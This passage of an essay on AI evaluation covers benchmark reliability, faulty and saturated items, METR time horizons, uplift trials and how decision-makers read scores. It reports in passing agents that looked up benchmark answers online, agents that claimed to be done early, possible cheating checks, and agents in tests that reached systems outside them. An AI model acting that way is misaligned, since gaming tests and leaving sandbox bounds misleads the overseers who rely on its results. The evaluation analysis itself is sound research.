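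It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to the tests that release decisions depend on. None of the four benchmarks has agents using tools, which makes runs more expensive. Ten repeats per item also leave many runs to cut, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once. The lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the extra caution for rates below 1% was never used, although Pilditch tested it separately.

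The range optstop reports for a group is also narrower than a reader might assume, because it describes the average success rate only on the items in that group. With 200 items and a between-item variance of 0.15, a 97% range for similar tasks in general would be about 12 points wide even with unlimited repeats. In one of Pilditch's simulations of pass/fail tests, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

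When a decision depends on a threshold, a precision target can also stop a test at the wrong point. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model scores above 50%, and the model has solved 8 of its first 40 items. The 97% range runs from about 6% to 34%, so the company already has enough evidence to decide. Narrowing the range to 5 points would take about 1,200 independent runs. Pilditch mentions another family of stopping rules, which end a test once the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis over another. A rule of that kind would suit this company better, because it would end the test now but continue it if the model had solved 20 of the 40 items.

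### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the post that introduced the tool, cites the institute's earlier finding that fixed token budgets can systematically understate what the best agents can do, especially newer ones. Some tests of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

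Suppose a new agent would solve 60% of a benchmark's 50 tasks with enough tokens, but solves only 40% under the limit that testers set for last year's models. With the variances used earlier, running each task eight times instead of once cuts the standard error from 7.1 points to 5.7, but the estimate is still centred on 40%. When the 20-point shortfall is included, the typical error falls only from 21.2 points to 20.8. The testers could instead run each task once with eight times the token limit, which would cost about the same or less. If that lets the agent reach 60%, the typical error is 7.1 points.

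The harness can have a similar effect. On *PaperBench*, o1 scored 13.2%, with a standard error of only 0.3 points after three runs on each paper. *PaperBench* reports that most of the models often finished early, either claiming to be done or saying that they were stuck. A second harness prevented agents from ending a run early and prompted them to work step by step. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking. More runs with the first harness would have made the scores more precise, but wouldn't have shown that the ranking depended on the harness.

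A bigger budget doesn't always help, though. When o1 worked for 36 hours on some of the papers, it made most of its progress in the first hour. Testers can check whether a bigger budget helps by giving an agent a much larger one on a few items. If its score is still rising at the usual limit, they should probably raise the limit before paying for repeat runs.

### Faulty items

Running a benchmark again doesn't correct tests that mark right answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 points of the total score, while the standard error of an 80% score from one full run is under 2 points.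 Anyone who wanted a more accurate score therefore had much more reason to pay for the audit than for a second run.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which tends to raise their scores. Because one fault lowers scores and the other raises them, it is hard to tell whether a given model's score is too high or too low. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026.

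OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient. Lenient tests can be just as misleading. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of the airline benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a flaw that an auditor who looked only at failures would have missed.

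Kapoor and colleagues paid for many runs before discovering that one of their harnesses for the same benchmark leaked data, which invalidated its results. They found the leak by having a language model search the records of what the agents had done. They also found agents that looked online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the tasks. Repeating the runs would only have produced more invalid results, so it makes sense to read the records of the first run before paying for a second.

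Graders make mistakes too, and a more expensive grader may not make fewer. PaperBench compared AI judges with human graders. The judge it chose cost $66 per paper and scored 0.83 on a measure that penalizes both wrongly credited and wrongly rejected work, while one that cost $830 scored 0.84.

Correcting a benchmark can be worthwhile even if it means removing items. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Other things being equal, this raises the standard error by about 8%. That is a small loss of precision in exchange for knowing that a failure is probably due to the model and not to an error in the question.

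Audits take experts' time, which the opening team may not have. If each task takes two hours to check, checking all 150 would take 300 hours, or nearly four weeks for two engineers. The engineers could start with the tasks that strong models fail and weaker ones pass, and add a sample of tasks that every model passes.

### Saturation

FrontierMath's Tier 4 didn't stay useful for long after its clean-up. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). More runs could show whether the next leading model solves 42 problems or 43, but it's hard to think of a decision that depends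 on the difference.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. For 60 text benchmarks, they compared the score gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from chance. On 29 of them, the gap was small enough to count as high or very high saturation.

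That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for test size. They treat a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate the results. For example, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a 400-item test, their saturation index is about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 (very high). Counting all 400 items lowers it to about 0.38 (moderate). When they used the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

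Among the 60 benchmarks, those with more items were also less saturated. This follows partly from how the index is defined, because more items mean less chance error, but it agrees with the variance formula. The benchmarks that hid their test questions were not clearly more or less saturated than the rest, though there were only four of them. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

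If the best models are bunched together at 45%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, a larger test may reveal real differences between them, so spending on precision can still be worthwhile. It usually isn't worthwhile when scores are near 100%, because anyone who wanted to know whether models can do the tasks already knows.

The exception is a task where each failure is expensive. A booking assistant that fails 1% of the time makes half as many mistakes as one that fails 2%, and an airline might well pay more for it. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart, testers would need about 2,300 items for each assistant. The items would also have to be very clean, because if 2% had wrong answer keys, a perfect assistant would appear to fail 2% of the time.

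For most other purposes, a saturated benchmark needs replacing. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says that GPQA, whose hardest questions Pilditch used to test optstop, is clearly saturated, as are many other reasoning benchmarks. These benchmarks usually consisted of easy-to-grade, text-only questions that human experts could solve within several hours and AI systems often couldn't. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these conditions. Its own *FrontierMath: Open Problems* doesn't require human experts to do better than AI, since it uses problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Other options are tasks that involve images, take longer or are harder to grade. Epoch AI thinks models have plenty of room to improve on all of these, but such benchmarks take more time and money to build.

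## Spending on realism: longer tasks, human baselines and trials with people

Most of Epoch AI's suggestions for replacing saturated benchmarks would also make tests more like real work. Wei's *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* describes a ladder that the think tank RAND uses to compare kinds of test. Each step up is more realistic and needs more money, time and expertise. The ladder runs from multiple-choice questions through open-ended questions and long tasks to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

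Wei calls uplift studies the most realistic tests "in vitro". RAND's ladder doesn't include studies of AI in actual use, but they fit above it, so the table adds them.

| Kind of test | What testers build | Whom they pay | What a good result shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Questions with fixed answers | Question writers and checkers | The model can recognise the right answer | Whether it could produce the answer itself |
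| Open answers | Questions and a marking guide | Writers and graders | The model can explain a fact or a step | Whether it could carry out the steps and recover from mistakes |
| Long tasks | A working environment with tools and a scorer | Engineers, and professionals who time the tasks | The model can finish a self-contained job | Colleagues, changing goals, and what people would do with the model |
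| Uplift study | A trial with a comparison group | Participants and supervisors | People like the participants do better with this model | Other people, other tasks and later models |
| Field study | Records or surveys of real use | Analysts with access to a workplace | What happened in that workplace | What would have happened without AI, and any misuse that hasn't happened yet |

Testers don't always need to run a more realistic evaluation. If a model does no better than guessing on questions about a laboratory method, even after serious elicitation, it probably won't help a novice much with that method, and the cheap test may be enough. A high score is less conclusive, since a model can answer the questions correctly and still be poor at guiding a novice through the lab work.

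The ladder is also only a rough guide to realism. An uplift study may give real people an artificial exercise, while a long task may come from a working software project.

### How METR times its tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-documented case of spending on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

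To find out how long a task takes, METR mostly pays contractors to do it. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and work in the same environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which stops one very slow person from dominating the average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

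METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. On such a curve, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 48-minute tasks.

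Contractor time is an odd measure of task length because contractors start without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code that staff had already solved. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If that ratio held in general, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take someone who knew the code 7 to 24 minutes, but the comparison covered only a handful of problems.

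Other errors may instead make the recorded times too short. METR ignores failed attempts, and contractors often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks. It left the failures out because some people gave up for lack of the right expertise, and because the pay scheme rewarded a quick guess or an early exit when another task promised better earnings. But when Kwa and colleagues applied the formula used for AI models to the contractors, it gave them a time horizon of only 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task.

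### What human times cost

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said that measuring how long people took on the main set of tasks cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost more. Long tasks are harder to time because they need specialists, who charge more and still often fail.

Suppose the opening team wants to time two successful attempts at each of its twenty new hacking tasks. If every attempt takes 24 working hours, whether or not it succeeds, and half of them fail, the team would need 1,920 hours of expert work, or twelve people working full time for four weeks. That is three-quarters of the human time behind METR's original result, and the team has only six weeks in total.

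The opening team could instead ask experts to estimate the times. METR (2026) compared the two methods and found that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, while about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Under METR's model of the errors, averaging two successful attempts would reduce the factor of three to two. For the opening team, 1,920 hours is a lot of time for this improvement, and the money might be better spent on additional tasks.

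Estimates are riskier if they all err in the same direction. In an article for METR (2026), one of the lead authors reported that adding random errors to the human times hardly changed the long-run trend. But a colleague pointed out that most of the longer tasks lack measured times, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. A sensible compromise for the opening team would be to time four or five of the twenty tasks and check whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

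Random errors don't fully cancel out either, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR overestimated. This raises the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower them by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

### A few long tasks can move the trend

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

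The extra tasks did improve precision. For Claude Opus 4.5, they reduced the top of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

They also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models were the same, and METR attributed most of the change to the new task mix and to chance. A company with a capability threshold of three hours would have found GPT-5 below it on the old suite and above it on the new one, although the uncertainty ranges of both estimates included three hours.

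Older models scored lower and newer ones higher, so progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models, so this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

The difference between a doubling time of 165 days and one of 131 days matters to forecasters. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite was 5.3 hours, and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take about five more doublings. That is 2.2 years at the slower rate and 1.8 years at the faster one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and says the exercise showed the importance of defining which tasks a suite should represent.

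Later results confirmed that a few tasks can change an estimate substantially. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks. Most of the drop came from removing a few machine learning research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop mostly reflects the noise in a small sample.

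The curve can also give odd estimates at the edge of the suite. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's original data. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, and their topics were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. METR staff replied that other curves give the same exponential trend, but one of the original authors agreed that the number and range of tasks was among the main limitations.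 This criticism is stronger against rankings of individual models than against the six-year trend, during which horizons grew from seconds to hours.

### Realism beyond longer tasks

Making tasks longer doesn't make them resemble real jobs. Lee's complaint that benchmark tasks are tidier than workplace ones also applies to METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues point out that a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt at these tasks, and that little in the task environment changes unless the agent changes it. When they rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", they found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although performance improved at a similar rate on both.

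According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents also perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Adding real-world conditions can also create risks that evaluation budgets omit. In 2026, agents in tests with live internet access reached systems outside the test.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend on tasks with checkable answers continued. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) puts the doubling time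 at about 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

By contrast, models did poorly on the judgment tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The old and new tasks would lead to much the same conclusion about whether AI can take over well-specified programming, but to different conclusions about whether it can run a research programme, because that job includes choosing useful experiments, which the older suite hardly tested.

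### Cutting the hardest tasks first

A team short of money may drop the longest tasks because they cost the most. Bova (2025) simulated the effects of doing this in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. In METR's data, the cost of running a model on a task roughly doubled when the time the task takes a human doubled. Bova assumed that this pattern would continue and that the length of tasks models can handle would keep doubling every seven months.

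In the simulation, a full evaluation covers tasks from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes only 10% of the time, with equal numbers of tasks for each doubling of length. On these assumptions, tasks of 40 to 80 hours cost about as much as all the shorter ones combined. A team that lost half its budget and cut the longest tasks first would therefore be left with tasks of up to about 40 hours.

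Bova then simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030 and recorded when each scoring method would show that models had crossed a danger threshold, set at a task length of about two weeks. One method extended the percentage scores that most benchmarks use by adding up success rates, with more credit for harder tasks. It worked well with a full budget. With a reduced budget it detected the crossing late, and larger cuts made it miss the crossing more often, because a model can't earn points on tasks that the team has removed.

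The other method, METR's fitted curve, showed no such delay even under large cuts, because it uses results on easier tasks to estimate how the model would do on the missing ones. Bova recommends using the curve more widely, which requires testers to record each task's difficulty.

That recommendation is sound for teams that would otherwise report a bare percentage, but the simulation probably makes the curve look more reliable than it is. The simulated models' success rates follow the same type of curve that the method fits. Real models don't fit that curve as neatly, and for Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternative curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Bova also assumed, rather than observed, that testers drop the hardest tasks first. A team that has to cut tasks could instead keep a few of the hardest and drop more from the middle of the range.

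### Novices in a laboratory

None of these tasks shows what a person can do with a model's help. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

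Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the whole sequence, or about four people and five people respectively. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

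The models of the time already scored well on biology benchmarks, so anyone relying on those scores might have expected AI to help novices a lot. The trial found no clear sign of this, which is an important correction. But its interval includes both AI moderately hindering novices and AI more than doubling their performance. A release manager who would add safeguards for a doubling but not for a 40% improvement couldn't use the trial to decide whether to add them.

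To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%, a trial would need about 700 participants, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Focusing on individual steps that more people complete would be cheaper, provided that success on those steps helps predict success on the whole procedure.

The participants did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

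### Experienced developers

METR's first trial of software developers, published in July 2025, also contradicted expectations. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took about 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

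Benchmark results had not suggested a slowdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour in METR's own tests. Rein told Filan that the trial had made him less sure how a time horizon translates into faster research, though he thought the two results conflicted less than they seemed. The results may differ partly because METR's human times come from contractors who are new to the code. The developers in the trial were closer to the maintainers who had been 5 to 18 times faster, so the AI had much less time to save them.

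The result was partly out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had released Claude 4 that May. METR reported the first results of its larger follow-up trial in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks. When people are reluctant to give up a useful tool, its benefit is harder to measure by random assignment, and paying participants more may only partly solve the problem.

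### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, kept the task realistic and accepted a tiny sample. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

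Both cases would have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the code ran, so realism changed the conclusion here. Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, weeks after GPT-5.6 first went to customers, while the models were still in use. Working this quickly limited them to two cases, which are too few to give a success rate. Those cases might still be enough for a research director deciding whether to let agents work without review, who would want to know that a specialist could reject work that seemed finished.

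### Watching AI in use

Field studies avoid artificial tasks, but they lack a comparison group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI to argue that real work is much messier than METR's tasks, and that AI completes much shorter pieces of it. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

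This is useful evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't describe ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do, because employees choose which tasks to hand over. If they give an agent mostly short jobs out of habit or caution, the records will contain few long successes.

METR's own field study, which it published in heavily redacted form in November 2026, pointed towards faster progress. METR staff spent months investigating how much Anthropic's models were speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

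According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the study seems to have changed the minds of the people who ran it. It was also unusually current, because it covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. But the conclusion about AI's share depends on judging what would have happened without AI, and the redactions make that judgment hard for outsiders to check. The finding doesn't contradict Naam's, because an agent that can't be trusted with a week-long project may still save researchers a lot of time by doing hundreds of short jobs.

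### When the answer arrives too late

Even METR's automated tests take staff time. The roughly 1,000 runs in a time horizon evaluation should take about a day, but METR says the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to choose a harness, restart broken runs and check whether the model cheated. In August 2026, METR's public list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

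Building new tasks takes much longer. Almost ten months passed between Time Horizon 1.1 and the November update. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they grew more than sixfold in that time. For the last six of those months, METR couldn't reliably measure the best models.

The value of a late result depends partly on what it found. If a trial shows that last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's more capable model probably helps them too, unless its safeguards have improved. A regulator can act on that result even after the tested model is no longer in use. A trial that found little benefit is less useful, because the next model may be the first to make a difference. The reassuring results in this section, from the laboratory and from METR's first group of developers, therefore go out of date fastest.

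A cheap benchmark can help testers decide when to repeat an expensive trial. They could run the same laboratory questions on the models from the trial and on each new release. If a new model scores about the same, testers have some reason to keep relying on the old trial. If it scores far better, they should plan another trial, which will start sooner if they have kept the protocol, the ethical approval and a list of willing participants.

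## What benchmark scores tell the people who must decide

Benchmark scores usually come out well before results from a trial with people, so they are often the first evidence a decision-maker sees. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States over Zoom in September 2024 about how they used benchmark scores. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy, and they included PhD students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The researchers then sorted 521 passages from the transcripts by theme.

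People in research, product and policy all relied on benchmarks to compare models. For researchers this was often enough, and one team leader said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy mostly wanted more evidence before they acted. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety benchmarks for a company got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model launchable based on a benchmark, since nobody could know how customers would use the model.

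A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model is good enough to use. One engineer imagined several models scoring between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. A law firm might want to wait for 95%, but if lawyers score 60%, the models are already doing very well. The test may also differ too much from the job. A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores didn't reflect how models did in clinical settings. Some of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed had built their own benchmarks that were closer to the real task, but even those were often not enough for a big decision.

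Low scores had more influence than high ones. A bad result could lead a team to look for a mistake or end the project, while a good result rarely got a model approved. Not everyone shared the software developer's experience. Hardy and colleagues marked 14 passages in which a score influenced a decision, 10 in which someone based a decision directly on a score, and only 2 in which the score made no difference.

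A test that can only rule models out may still be very useful. A model that can't answer simple questions about a contract is useless to a bank that wants an assistant to review contracts, so the bank can avoid paying for a pilot. A model that answers them all might still miss an unusual clause. When a test measures dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring.

Hardy and colleagues' sample is small and not very representative. They recruited through professional contacts, recommendations and social media, and 16 of the 19 participants were men. Few participants had decided against using benchmarks. Only three worked in policy, which is too few to show how governments decide. Participants may also have made their own decisions sound better than they were.

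### Direction and level

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist and one of Hardy's co-authors, offers an explanation for the split between researchers and everyone else. He borrows two terms that the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced in 1967 for judging educational programmes. *Formative* evaluation happens during development and helps people improve what they are making, while *summative* evaluation happens at the end and judges whether the result works.

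A developer comparing two versions of a model mainly needs to know which is better, so a score that is 10 points too high for both won't mislead her. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough to permit needs the absolute score to be accurate. Koyejo compares a benchmark in formative use to a compass and one in summative use to a certificate, and thinks that critics of benchmarks and researchers who defend them are usually talking about different uses.

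The harm from a mistake also tends to fall on different people. A team that misreads a formative score may waste a training run. When a model passes a summative test it should have failed, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the testing. A company can try a product on its own staff before committing to it. Regulators have less room to experiment, and if they write a score into a rule, developers will start to optimise for it.

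Some final decisions need only a comparison, though. A buyer who knows that either of two coding assistants would do only needs to know which is better. Conversely, some development decisions depend on the level of the score, such as a developer's internal rule that a model must score 50% before the next stage. Koyejo allows for such cases and says that who is reading a score is only a rough guide to what it has to show.

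Decision-makers who don't know what a model's score means on its own can sometimes still learn something by comparing it with an earlier model's score. Suppose last year's model has been on the market for a year with certain safeguards and has caused no serious incidents. If a new model scores no higher on the relevant tests, the release manager has some reason to release it with the same safeguards. She still has to ask whether attackers have found new ways around them, and the comparison won't help her with a flagship model that scores far higher than anything before it.

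### How well the order of models holds

The best evidence that a benchmark can rank models correctly but misstate how well they perform comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new 10,000-photo test for ImageNet, a set of labelled photos that researchers had used to compare models for almost ten years. The new photos came from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period. Paid online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then checked the labels under the original instructions.

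Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The model that scored best on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. A company that approved any model recognising at least 75% of the photos would have approved at least thirty of the models on the old test and none on the new one.

The order hardly changed. The leader slipped to third, the fourth-placed model moved up to first, and AlexNet, the oldest of the well-known neural networks in the comparison, stayed in 64th place. A straight line fitted the results well:

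new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The 1.11 helps explain the drop. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old photos, each extra point on the old test should have brought less than a point on the new one. It brought slightly more, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were probably a little harder. They then made three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photos, varying how many workers had picked each photo as an example of its category. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original test to 2.1 points above it, a spread of about 14 points from a detail few readers of a benchmark would think to ask about.

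There is some similar evidence for language models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when the questions were reworded, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares results on a popular arithmetic test and a new equivalent. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new test, and several model families did consistently worse, while the leading models of the time hardly changed. Uneven drops like these can change the ranking. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 74% would end up behind one that stayed at 78%.

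Recht's result may depend on a condition that no longer holds. Most of the image models were trained on the same fixed set of photos. Recht and colleagues suggest this may have limited how far anyone could fit a model to the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include more material resembling the test than others do. Koyejo cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt showing that this difference distorts comparisons between model families even when nobody cheats.

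*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo 3, an open model, on close variants of the murder mysteries in a reasoning test called MuSR, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. Its score rose from 66% to about 86%, slightly above the 84% that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored without any such training. Olmo 3's scores on six other benchmarks didn't get worse, so a buyer who checked those would have had no warning.

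Saturation can also hide which model is better. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on one materials science benchmark but were 18.7 points apart on a harder one, according to *FrontierMat* (2026). Small differences are unreliable on harder tests too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that rewording the prompts moved some models by up to seven places in the ranking by overall score. The rank correlation between wordings was 0.683, so about 84% of pairs of models kept their order.

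Most of the changes in rank in that German test were among models in the middle of the table, where scores were very close. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the wordings, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. A ministry could safely use *MÖVE* to rule out the weakest models. It should treat the models in the middle as tied and choose among them by price or by testing them on its own documents.

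Buyers like this can use a small budget well by checking whether the models rank the same after a change that matters to them. They could reword 100 questions in their own staff's style, or run the top two models in the harness they plan to use. If the same model wins each time, they have learned more than they would from rerunning the original questions.

### What developers and outsiders report

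Decision-makers can't act on results that don't exist. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied which of seven social impacts people had tested and how much detail they had published. They reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with model releases and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each impact, where 0 meant no evaluation and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly.

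| Topic | Release reports with no evaluation (of 186) | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 (67%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 121 (65%) | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 109 (59%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 154 (83%) | 162 |
| Financial cost | 100 (54%) | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 (92%) | 0 |

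The last column counts each model separately, so one source that tested ten models adds ten results.

Developers averaged 0.77 for detail, and outsiders averaged 2.64. This comparison overstates the outsiders' advantage, because a developer's report got a 0 for every topic it left out, while Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of these topics. The counts in the table are more useful for deciding where to spend money. Two-thirds of release reports had nothing on bias, but outsiders have published hundreds of results, and a funder can pay for more.

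Money for testing won't do much about the bottom row. Only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, where they worked and what it paid them. A government that wants this information would do better to require disclosure than to fund a new benchmark. The same is partly true of energy use, although developers used to report it more often. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that commercial incentives explain this gap more than technical difficulty does.

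Outside testing also concentrates on well-known models. Google's models had 127 outside results on sensitive content, while those of G42, a provider in the United Arab Emirates, had one. Someone considering a lesser-known model may have to pay for tests whose results are often free to read for a well-known one.

The study measures how fully people report their tests, so a well-described but badly designed test could still get a 3. It covers models before anyone builds them into a product. It also leaves out the tests that the UK AI Security Institute and METR run with developers, because these deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The table therefore can't show how well testers cover dangerous capabilities.

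### Evidence from people using AI

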